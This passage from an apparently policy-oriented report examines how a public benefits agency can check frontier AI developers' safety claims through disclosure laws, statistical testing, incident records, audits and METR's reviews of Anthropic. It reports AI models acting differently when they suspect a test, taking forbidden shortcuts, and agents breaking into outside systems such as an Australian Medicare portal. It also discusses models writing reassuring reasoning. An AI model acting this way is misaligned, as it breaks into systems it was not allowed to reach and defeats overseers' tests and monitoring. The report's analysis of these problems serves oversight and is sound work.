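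The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says basic questions are still open a year after the law passed, including how detailed a framework should be. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. For now, a buyer can read the disclosures but should not assume an official has checked them.

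Some of the most relevant evidence stays confidential, including the quarterly reports that developers must send California on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. These reports could cover the unreleased models that would be difficult to cover through EU procurement conditions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have weak incentives to mislead in such reports, because a written record could be used against them later. This argument is persuasive for false test results, but less so for assurances too vague to be proved wrong.

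New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish transparency reports on their models. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a system card can serve as the transparency report, and developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must justify the redactions and keep records of them.

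Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer for false statements, but claimants cannot sue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendment, put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

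In the EU, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the act's original timetable let the European Commission fine developers from August 2026. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore has a more complete set of documents than most buyers.

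| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | What any buyer can read | What goes only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety frameworks and justifications for material changes | Quarterly reports on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks and transparency reports, possibly redacted | Incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties | What the developer publishes | Full frameworks and updates |

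A public buyer may not be among the officials in the last column. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Purchasing agencies would benefit only if the states also gave them access, or if the regulators told them which developers had serious problems.

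### Vague commitments and quiet changes

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A developer that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so applying older industries' standards to a young one explains only part of the low scores.

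The wording of the frameworks was often too loose to check. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a framework says the developer will pause "as appropriate", an official at the benefits agency cannot tell afterwards whether the developer broke its promise. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

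These scores rate developers' written frameworks, and a developer may be more or less careful in practice than its framework requires. Several developers have also revised their frameworks since the study, so a buyer should check which version a published score refers to.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and checked whether a reader of the developer's own changelog or announcement would learn about each material change to a commitment. Eight revisions came with such an account, and readers would not have learned about 64% of the 392 material changes in them. For about half of these, the account mentioned the general type of commitment but not the change itself. The rest, 30% of all the changes, were not mentioned at all. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

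75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated research, and gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An early OpenAI framework included a promise to continue enabling external research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and its 12-item changelog omitted this change.

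Developers also added 173 commitments in these revisions, so the 75% figure does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. They did leave 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. But Zhu wrote the coding rules and used Claude models to apply and recheck them, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 30% figure is more dependable than the 64% figure.

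A buyer can cheaply detect unannounced changes by saving a dated copy of the framework and comparing it with each new version. It has to save the copy itself, because developers replaced nine files in Zhu's collection without changing the version label or the web address. Comparison software would show every altered sentence, but someone would still have to judge which changes matter.

The tests in a system card are harder to judge. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to report AI tests, warns that a completeness score measures how well a developer documented a test, not how rigorous the test was. A developer could score well by describing 200 easy questions in full detail. The benefits agency would learn more by writing its own questions.

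### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agency gives the assistant 1,000 past files to summarize, and experienced staff find no errors in the summaries. The assistant could still have a failure rate above zero, because those files may not include one that it gets wrong.

If the assistant fails on each file with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3 failures in 1,000 uses. An agency that handles 400,000 files a year could still get as many as 1,200 faulty summaries a year.

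| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty summaries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 12 |

The true rate may be much lower than the upper bound. But an assistant that fails once in 1,000 files, and so produces 400 faulty summaries a year, still has about a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If the staff find one error instead of none, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 in 1,000.

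The calculation also assumes that the test files resemble the files the assistant will handle. If staff choose tidy files because they are easier to mark, the result applies only to tidy files. A mixed sample can also hide a weakness. If 50 of the 1,000 test files involve part-time earnings and the assistant makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is still about 6%. If 20,000 claimants a year have part-time earnings, all 1,200 possible errors could fall on them. The agency should test more files from the groups that an error would hurt most, and calculate a separate bound for each group.

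The test files may also not be independent of each other. If the agency tests 100 copies of one file that differ only in the claimant's name, it learns much less than it would from 100 different files. The staff who mark the summaries must be able to recognise an error, and the result no longer applies if the developer changes the model.

The formula helps little with assessing deliberate misuse. A buyer might send a model 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack and see it refuse every one. But an attacker does not choose requests at random. He can reword a request until one version works, then reuse it. The buyer's test would show that simple requests fail, but would not establish a limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

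Ordinary access may also let a buyer read some of the reasoning a model writes before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that the amount depends on the vendor. Anthropic can return the reasoning itself, OpenAI provides only summaries for its reasoning models, and Google shows the full text in its own console but not through the interface that other software uses. This text could help the agency find where the assistant misapplied a rule. But sensible reasoning doesn't prove that the process was sound, because models sometimes write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer.

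### Models that suspect a test

Tests are also less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

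A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may reject it, or may behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a narrower measure, based on readings of the model's internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts, these readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives almost no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A buyer needs that information to correct a test result.

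One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A buyer who had tested Fable 5.2 with that line would have underestimated the shortcut rate almost fivefold. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

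After 1,000 clean tests that the model recognised as tests, the 3/*n* bound therefore limits only how often the model fails in tests it recognises. More tests of the same kind would tighten that bound without showing how the model behaves the rest of the time. Developers have the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

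A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test is probably less of a problem for the benefits agency than for a laboratory testing for sabotage. If the assistant misreads the earnings rules because it cannot apply them, suspecting a test will not help it apply them correctly. The problem is more serious when the model can behave well but may choose not to, for example when an agent could skip a required check and report that it had done it.

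A buyer also has a supply of real work, which many laboratories lack. The agency could mix old files with known outcomes into the assistant's daily caseload, in the usual format and without a label. It would have to protect the claimants' privacy without replacing every name with "Test Person", which could reveal the test. It could then compare the error rate in these files with the rate in its formal tests. A large difference, whatever the cause, would be a warning that the formal tests may not reflect how the assistant performs in daily use.

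### The incident record

A developer's past incidents are evidence of how its systems behave in practice, but buyers may learn about them late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

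Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. By 24 September the breach was public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

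If the benefits agency had been about to sign a contract for an OpenAI model on 1 September, no search could have found the breach. OpenAI had known about it for at least 20 days, but the government whose portal the agent had entered still did not know.

Sometimes the developer is also unaware of what its models have done. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic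 then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A buyer choosing Claude on 31 July would have known about three of the four incidents. Anthropic itself did not know about the fourth, which had happened at least six months earlier. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released versions. The incidents are therefore probably better evidence of how the company set up its tests than of how its public models behave.

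A short incident list is weak evidence of safety, because it may belong to a careful developer or to one that has never searched its transcripts. If buyers only counted incidents, they would penalise Anthropic for scanning 481 million transcripts and reward a competitor that had scanned none. Buyers can learn more by comparing when each incident happened, when the developer found it, and when the affected people heard about it. They can also check whether the developer or someone else found the problem, and what the developer changed afterwards.

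The disclosure laws will fill only some of the gaps. SB 53 did not cover an earlier OpenAI hack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York will require reports of critical safety incidents but exempts them from public records law. Its definition of these incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but a breach like the one in Australia, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Members of the public will also be able to report incidents to the state, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. A caseworker could do so, but only for something she had seen herself.

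### What open weights add

With downloadable weights, a buyer can test a model in private for as long as it likes. The benefits agency could use claimants' complete files, because they would stay on its servers. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train the next version to answer them. The agency could afford 100,000 tests more easily if it paid only for computing time, but its staff would still have to mark the answers or automate the marking reliably.

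Because the agency controls its copy, a second team could also repeat a sample of the tests on an identical model, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. If the results differed, an update could not be the reason. Specialists could go further and examine the model's internal states, or remove its safeguards to see what a criminal could do with it. These advantages hold only if the agency uses the same copy it tested. If it tests the published weights and then buys access from a cloud provider that runs a compressed version, it has tested a different system from the one it uses.

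Weights reveal much less about the company that made them. They do not show whether the developer tested if the model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, whether managers overruled their safety staff, or how well the company protects models it has not published. A buyer also cannot fully recover the training data from the weights.

The accompanying documents often leave these questions unanswered. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections frequently contain general warnings, for example that a model may generate harmful content, without describing how the developer tested the model or which failures it saw. Many cards also omit the other models used to make the one on offer. For example, a developer may train a model on another model's answers, and if the card omits this, the buyer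 cannot tell where the refusals or biases came from. Popular models did not have more complete documents than obscure ones, so the agency cannot treat a high download count as a sign that others have checked.

### Management-system certificates

An integrator or developer may also offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. A certification firm examines the system and normally issues a three-year certificate, with yearly checks. The company seeking the certificate usually pays the firm, which creates the same conflict of interest as in factory audits.

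The certificate shows that an auditor found the company's management system met the standard within a stated scope. A company with no process for recording complaints or assessing the effects of its AI should not pass, so an agency choosing between two unknown integrators might reasonably prefer a certified one. But the standard does not set a maximum error rate or list capabilities too dangerous to release. The company decides which risks it can accept, and the auditor checks how it reached and recorded that decision.

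The agency should first check who holds the certificate and what it covers. A cloud provider's certificate might cover its hosting service but not the model that runs on it, and an integrator's might cover only product design in one office. Even if the integrator's certificate covers the assistant, the integrator could keep it while the assistant misread part-time earnings, as long as the company logged the complaints, reviewed them on schedule and followed its own procedure for deciding what to fix.

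## What can be checked only with access to the developer?

A buyer can test a model's answers and save dated copies of the developer's promises, but it cannot see what happens inside the company. Someone has to read internal records and talk to staff to find out how the developer trained a model, or what managers did when a researcher raised a concern. The benefits agency has no right to do either, and its integrator probably has no such right to pass on. Both therefore depend on an outside assessor, an independent organisation that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety practices.

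### Six claims that ordinary access cannot settle

| Claim | Evidence needed | Access needed | Who could have that access | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model as it describes | Data sources, grading rules, and a log of training errors | Training records and the researchers who kept them | An assessor working inside the company | How the training affected the model's goals |
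| It ran the tests and reported them in full | Every test it started, with dates, model versions and raw results | Test logs, and permission to repeat a sample | An outside assessor or a government institute | Whether the model recognised the tests, and which dangers nobody tested for |
| It protects the model weights | Access logs, a list of people who can copy the weights, and results of simulated break-ins | Security systems, and permission to attack them | A government security team or a specialist firm | Thefts that nobody detected, and disloyal staff |
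| It controls its own use of models | Which models its staff use, with what permissions, and what monitoring has caught | Internal systems and records of what agents did | An assessor working inside the company | Anything the monitoring missed |
| It followed its safety framework | Test results set against thresholds, with the decisions and exceptions that followed | Minutes, internal messages and the people who decided | An auditor or a regulator | Decisions nobody wrote down, and promises too vague to break |
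| Staff can raise concerns safely | Complaints, management's replies, and what later happened to the people who complained | Confidential interviews away from managers | A regulator, or an assessor that protects names | Concerns that staff never raised |

Anthropic has disclosed training problems that no customer could have found. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, they include exposing its models' written reasoning to grading and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Grading matters because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reassuring text, whatever it then does. Before using the assistant's reasoning to find out why it misread a rule, the benefits agency would need to know whether the developer had graded such text. The same report also covers a case in which agents with access to sensitive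 resources ran inside the company without monitoring or restrictions.

Outsiders cannot reproduce some of a developer's evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored so highly on most of its autonomy tests that the tests were no longer very informative. The non-profit evaluator METR found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge how far its models could automate research. The staff may have been well placed to judge, but they worked for the company whose risk they were rating, and a buyer could not question them.

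Even full access to a developer's decisions may not settle whether it behaved safely, because the answer depends on what it promised. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may well be useful when models change every few months, but an auditor who checked only compliance with that framework could pass the company without examining how it used its models internally.

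### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most informative outside review of a developer's safety argument so far is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developer did not intend.

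Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in ways Anthropic knew of or only in particular situations. The argument is fairly robust if these claims are independent, because one can fail while the others hold. However, several of them rely on Anthropic's own tests and monitoring, so a single blind spot could weaken more than one claim.

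The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic began offering assessors wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after the company commented, but say they changed none of their conclusions.

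METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capabilities weakens as models improve, so a buyer choosing a model in December could not rely on it without fresh evidence about what the newer model can do.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A risk report is useful to a buyer only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different report. Suppose a buyer starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high. Suppose also that the developer's method would report "low risk" in 95% of cases where the risk is low, and in 60% of cases where it is high. The chance that the risk is high, given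 a reassuring report, is then

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%.

The report reduces the buyer's suspicion by only about a third. If the method missed 5% of the high-risk cases, the same reassuring report would reduce it to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real miss rate. METR's doubt about the methods therefore matters to a buyer at least as much as its agreement with the conclusion.

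Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence they read was true. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish this finding, but a buyer still does not know what the examples were or how much weaker the monitoring is.

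### What wider access added

METR had more access for an earlier review, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) the passages redacted from a later report and an internal review, and METR found some of the supporting claims weak. A buyer who reads only that METR "reviewed" a report would not know whether the reviewers had questioned Anthropic's staff.

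Access to the model can be just as limited. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface, with the model's reasoning visible. It ran a few of its own tests and otherwise relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

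Anthropic announced much wider access on 15 October, saying in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can still require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

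The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from models that speed up AI research, but thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold determines when a developer has to take further steps, so this disagreement could affect what Anthropic's policy required of it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so an assessor has to check both which version applied on the day of the decision and whether the model crossed it.

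The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of wider access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who might interpret it differently, cannot see it.

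Preparing for an outside assessor can be useful even before the assessor starts work. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which its first search for break-ins had missed. The company might have found them later anyway.

METR has also put the same questions to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Except where the report notes otherwise, no company withheld anything important to METR's conclusions. A common assessment is more useful to a buyer than four separate ones because the buyer can use it to compare the developers. But companies that stay out of a voluntary pilot may be the ones a buyer most needs to know about.

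### How governments test models before release

AISI, the British government's testing institute, examines some frontier models before release and can also test versions that the public cannot use. For example, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. An ordinary customer who tried the same exercise would mostly learn how well the safeguards work.

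In that test, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in its cyber tests at the time. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate investigations. It was good to have both, because AISI had an interest in blaming the model and Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test.

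In the United States, developers give the government access voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. President Trump's executive order of 2 June made pre-release review a formal option. The order asks for about a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

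A month is longer than METR had with Mythos 5.1 and is probably enough to run existing tests, but it may not be enough to investigate a surprising result, correct the model and test it again. Developers also take part voluntarily, so a company that disliked the government's findings could decline to submit its next model.

The order also provides for classified tests of what models can do, according to the summary in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). Secrecy is reasonable for the details of a cyberattack test, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about the rules of the review process is harder to defend. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, in a letter posted by ARI (2026). While the framework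 is confidential, a benefits agency cannot tell whether a government review covered the version it is buying, or whether the developer fixed what the reviewers found.

Unlike private assessors, government testers can receive secret intelligence about attackers and do not need the developer's business. But a state that wants its companies to lead the world in AI may be reluctant to publish bad results. Tests of a model also do not cover most of the items in the table above. For example, an institute that finds a model is good at hacking may still not know whether the developer silenced the employee who first noticed.

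### Graded audits

The words "independently audited" can describe either a two-week test or a year-long audit inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show the difference. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes the idea. AVERI is a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI.

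The paper defines frontier AI auditing as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. They examine a system for a limited time at AAL-1 and verify continuously at AAL-4, where their methods should still work if the company tries to deceive them. A higher level gives readers more reason to trust the findings.

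Auditors need more access and more money to check a developer's claims thoroughly, and more still to check for deception. For example, if a developer says that only 40 people can copy its model weights, an auditor with limited access might accept a list of 40 names. A more thorough auditor would compare the list with the system's access records, and one who suspected deception would also have to confirm that nobody had altered those records.

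*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audits have a wider scope than most current tests, covering a company's public products, its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. It proposes AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An assurance level measures how far to trust the audit, not how safe the company is. A developer that has had only an AAL-1 audit could be more careful than one that underwent an AAL-4 audit and failed it badly. A procurement official would therefore need the audit's scope and findings as well as its level. Awarding points for the level alone would repeat the mistake of the clothing brands that relied on a certificate without checking what the inspectors had examined.

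AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage says these donors know where the problems are and want more accountability. That may be true, but a body that sets standards for auditors should show that its donors do not influence those standards. The Decoder also reports that, without a legal requirement, demands from business customers and insurers could push developers to accept audits. Governments, as customers, could add to that pressure.

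### The White House accord

Outside audits of six companies are due to begin soon. On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no deadlines. After meeting the companies in December, the White House published the following dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

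| What each company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A review of compliance by an independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

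The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract before knowing what it will audit against. Since the standards are internal, two companies could set different minimums and both pass. The order of the deadlines could still help if the auditors can comment on the standards before the companies adopt them. But an auditor that helps write a standard should not be the only judge of whether it is good enough.

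Little is known about how independent the auditors will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or give the auditor instructions that leave out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, independent quality reviews and reports that state what the auditors left out.

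In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commercial auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who can charge less because they do less work. The auditors in Gujarat faced this problem when plants paid them too little to cover proper measurements. Both authors work for firms that sell audits and would probably gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors. Their criticism is still sound, but their preferred rules might favour firms that are good at checking paperwork over specialists who can make a model misbehave.

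The benefits agency is not a party to the accord and has no rights under it. It cannot demand an auditor's report unless its contract with the integrator provides for one. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, are not among the six signatories, so an agency that buys through them may have a vendor that has made no such promise.

### Do the new arrangements avoid the failures of factory audits?

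Audits of factories and polluting plants worked better when the company did not choose the auditor, the fee covered the cost of the audit, a second team repeated some of the checks, and someone had to act on the findings. Audit arrangements for frontier AI meet few of these conditions.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Government institutes | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Anthropic | The government, but US developers decide whether to take part | The developer |
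| Who pays? | METR tested Mythos 5.1 without payment | Taxpayers | Probably the developer, which hires the auditor |
| What can the public read? | Conclusions and some evidence | Some British reports, but not the American framework | Not specified |
| Who decides what happens after a bad finding? | Anthropic | Mostly the developer | The developer, with review by a board committee |

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the one that arises when a company picks its own reviewer. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to several other organisations. A buyer should ask what other business each has with the company. Anthropic's trust, which is separate from its management, could choose the reviewer instead, since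 it may request an outside review of a risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August report.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR's staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

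The objection about social ties is serious, but METR's record counts against the idea that those ties have made it lenient. It called Anthropic's report far from adequate while the company could still veto the review. But this is one case, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften its criticism without being asked. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR has so far agreed that the risk was low, and nobody has seen what happens when it concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

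More assessors would help only if they could check one another's work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. A developer could make tests of its hosted models repeatable by keeping a frozen copy of each model it releases. A second team could then rerun a random sample of the tests, as in Gujarat. It could not rerun the interviews, but it could conduct its own.

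None of the deadlines deals with liability. If an auditor approved a developer's security and a thief then copied the weights, the people harmed might have no claim against the auditor, much as the families in Karachi could not make RINA pay through the OECD's complaints procedure. Unlimited liability would force non-profit evaluators that work unpaid to stop, because they could not afford it. A more reasonable rule would hold assessors liable for statements they knew to be false and for tests they reported but never ran. Legislators could also settle who chooses the assessor. The House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

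### Why developers limit access

Developers give two main reasons for keeping evidence private. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as information about its computing power and training. The first reason is strong, because it would be dangerous to publish a full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon, or a map of the systems that protect the model's weights. Each additional person with access to those systems is also someone a thief could bribe or trick.

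But these arguments apply more to publication than to inspection. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, so they can read sensitive records without taking them away. A government institute can use people with security clearance. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats legitimate secrecy as a reason for audits, since outsiders cannot judge a developer from public documents if the important details must stay private.

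Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information, because keeping them benefits the company whether or not it makes anyone safer. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing a method that speeds up research could help less careful developers build dangerous models sooner, but it would also reduce Anthropic's lead. An outsider cannot tell which of these concerns decided a particular redaction, but a referee who had seen the evidence could, especially if the developer had to justify each redaction to somebody it did not employ.

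Another objection is cost. Desai warns that smaller developers could drop out if assessments become too expensive, leaving buyers with even fewer companies to choose from. The answer is to match the depth of an assessment to the danger of the model. A small company whose model summarises letters does not need six evaluators in its office, but a company whose model can break into a hospital network should be able to afford them.

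When an assessor's access is confidential, the public still has to trust the assessor's judgement. The evidence behind METR's November study was ambiguous even to the people who had all of it, so a second assessor with the same access might reach a different conclusion. A buyer would learn more from two assessors who disagreed and explained why than from one whose reasons the buyer could not read.

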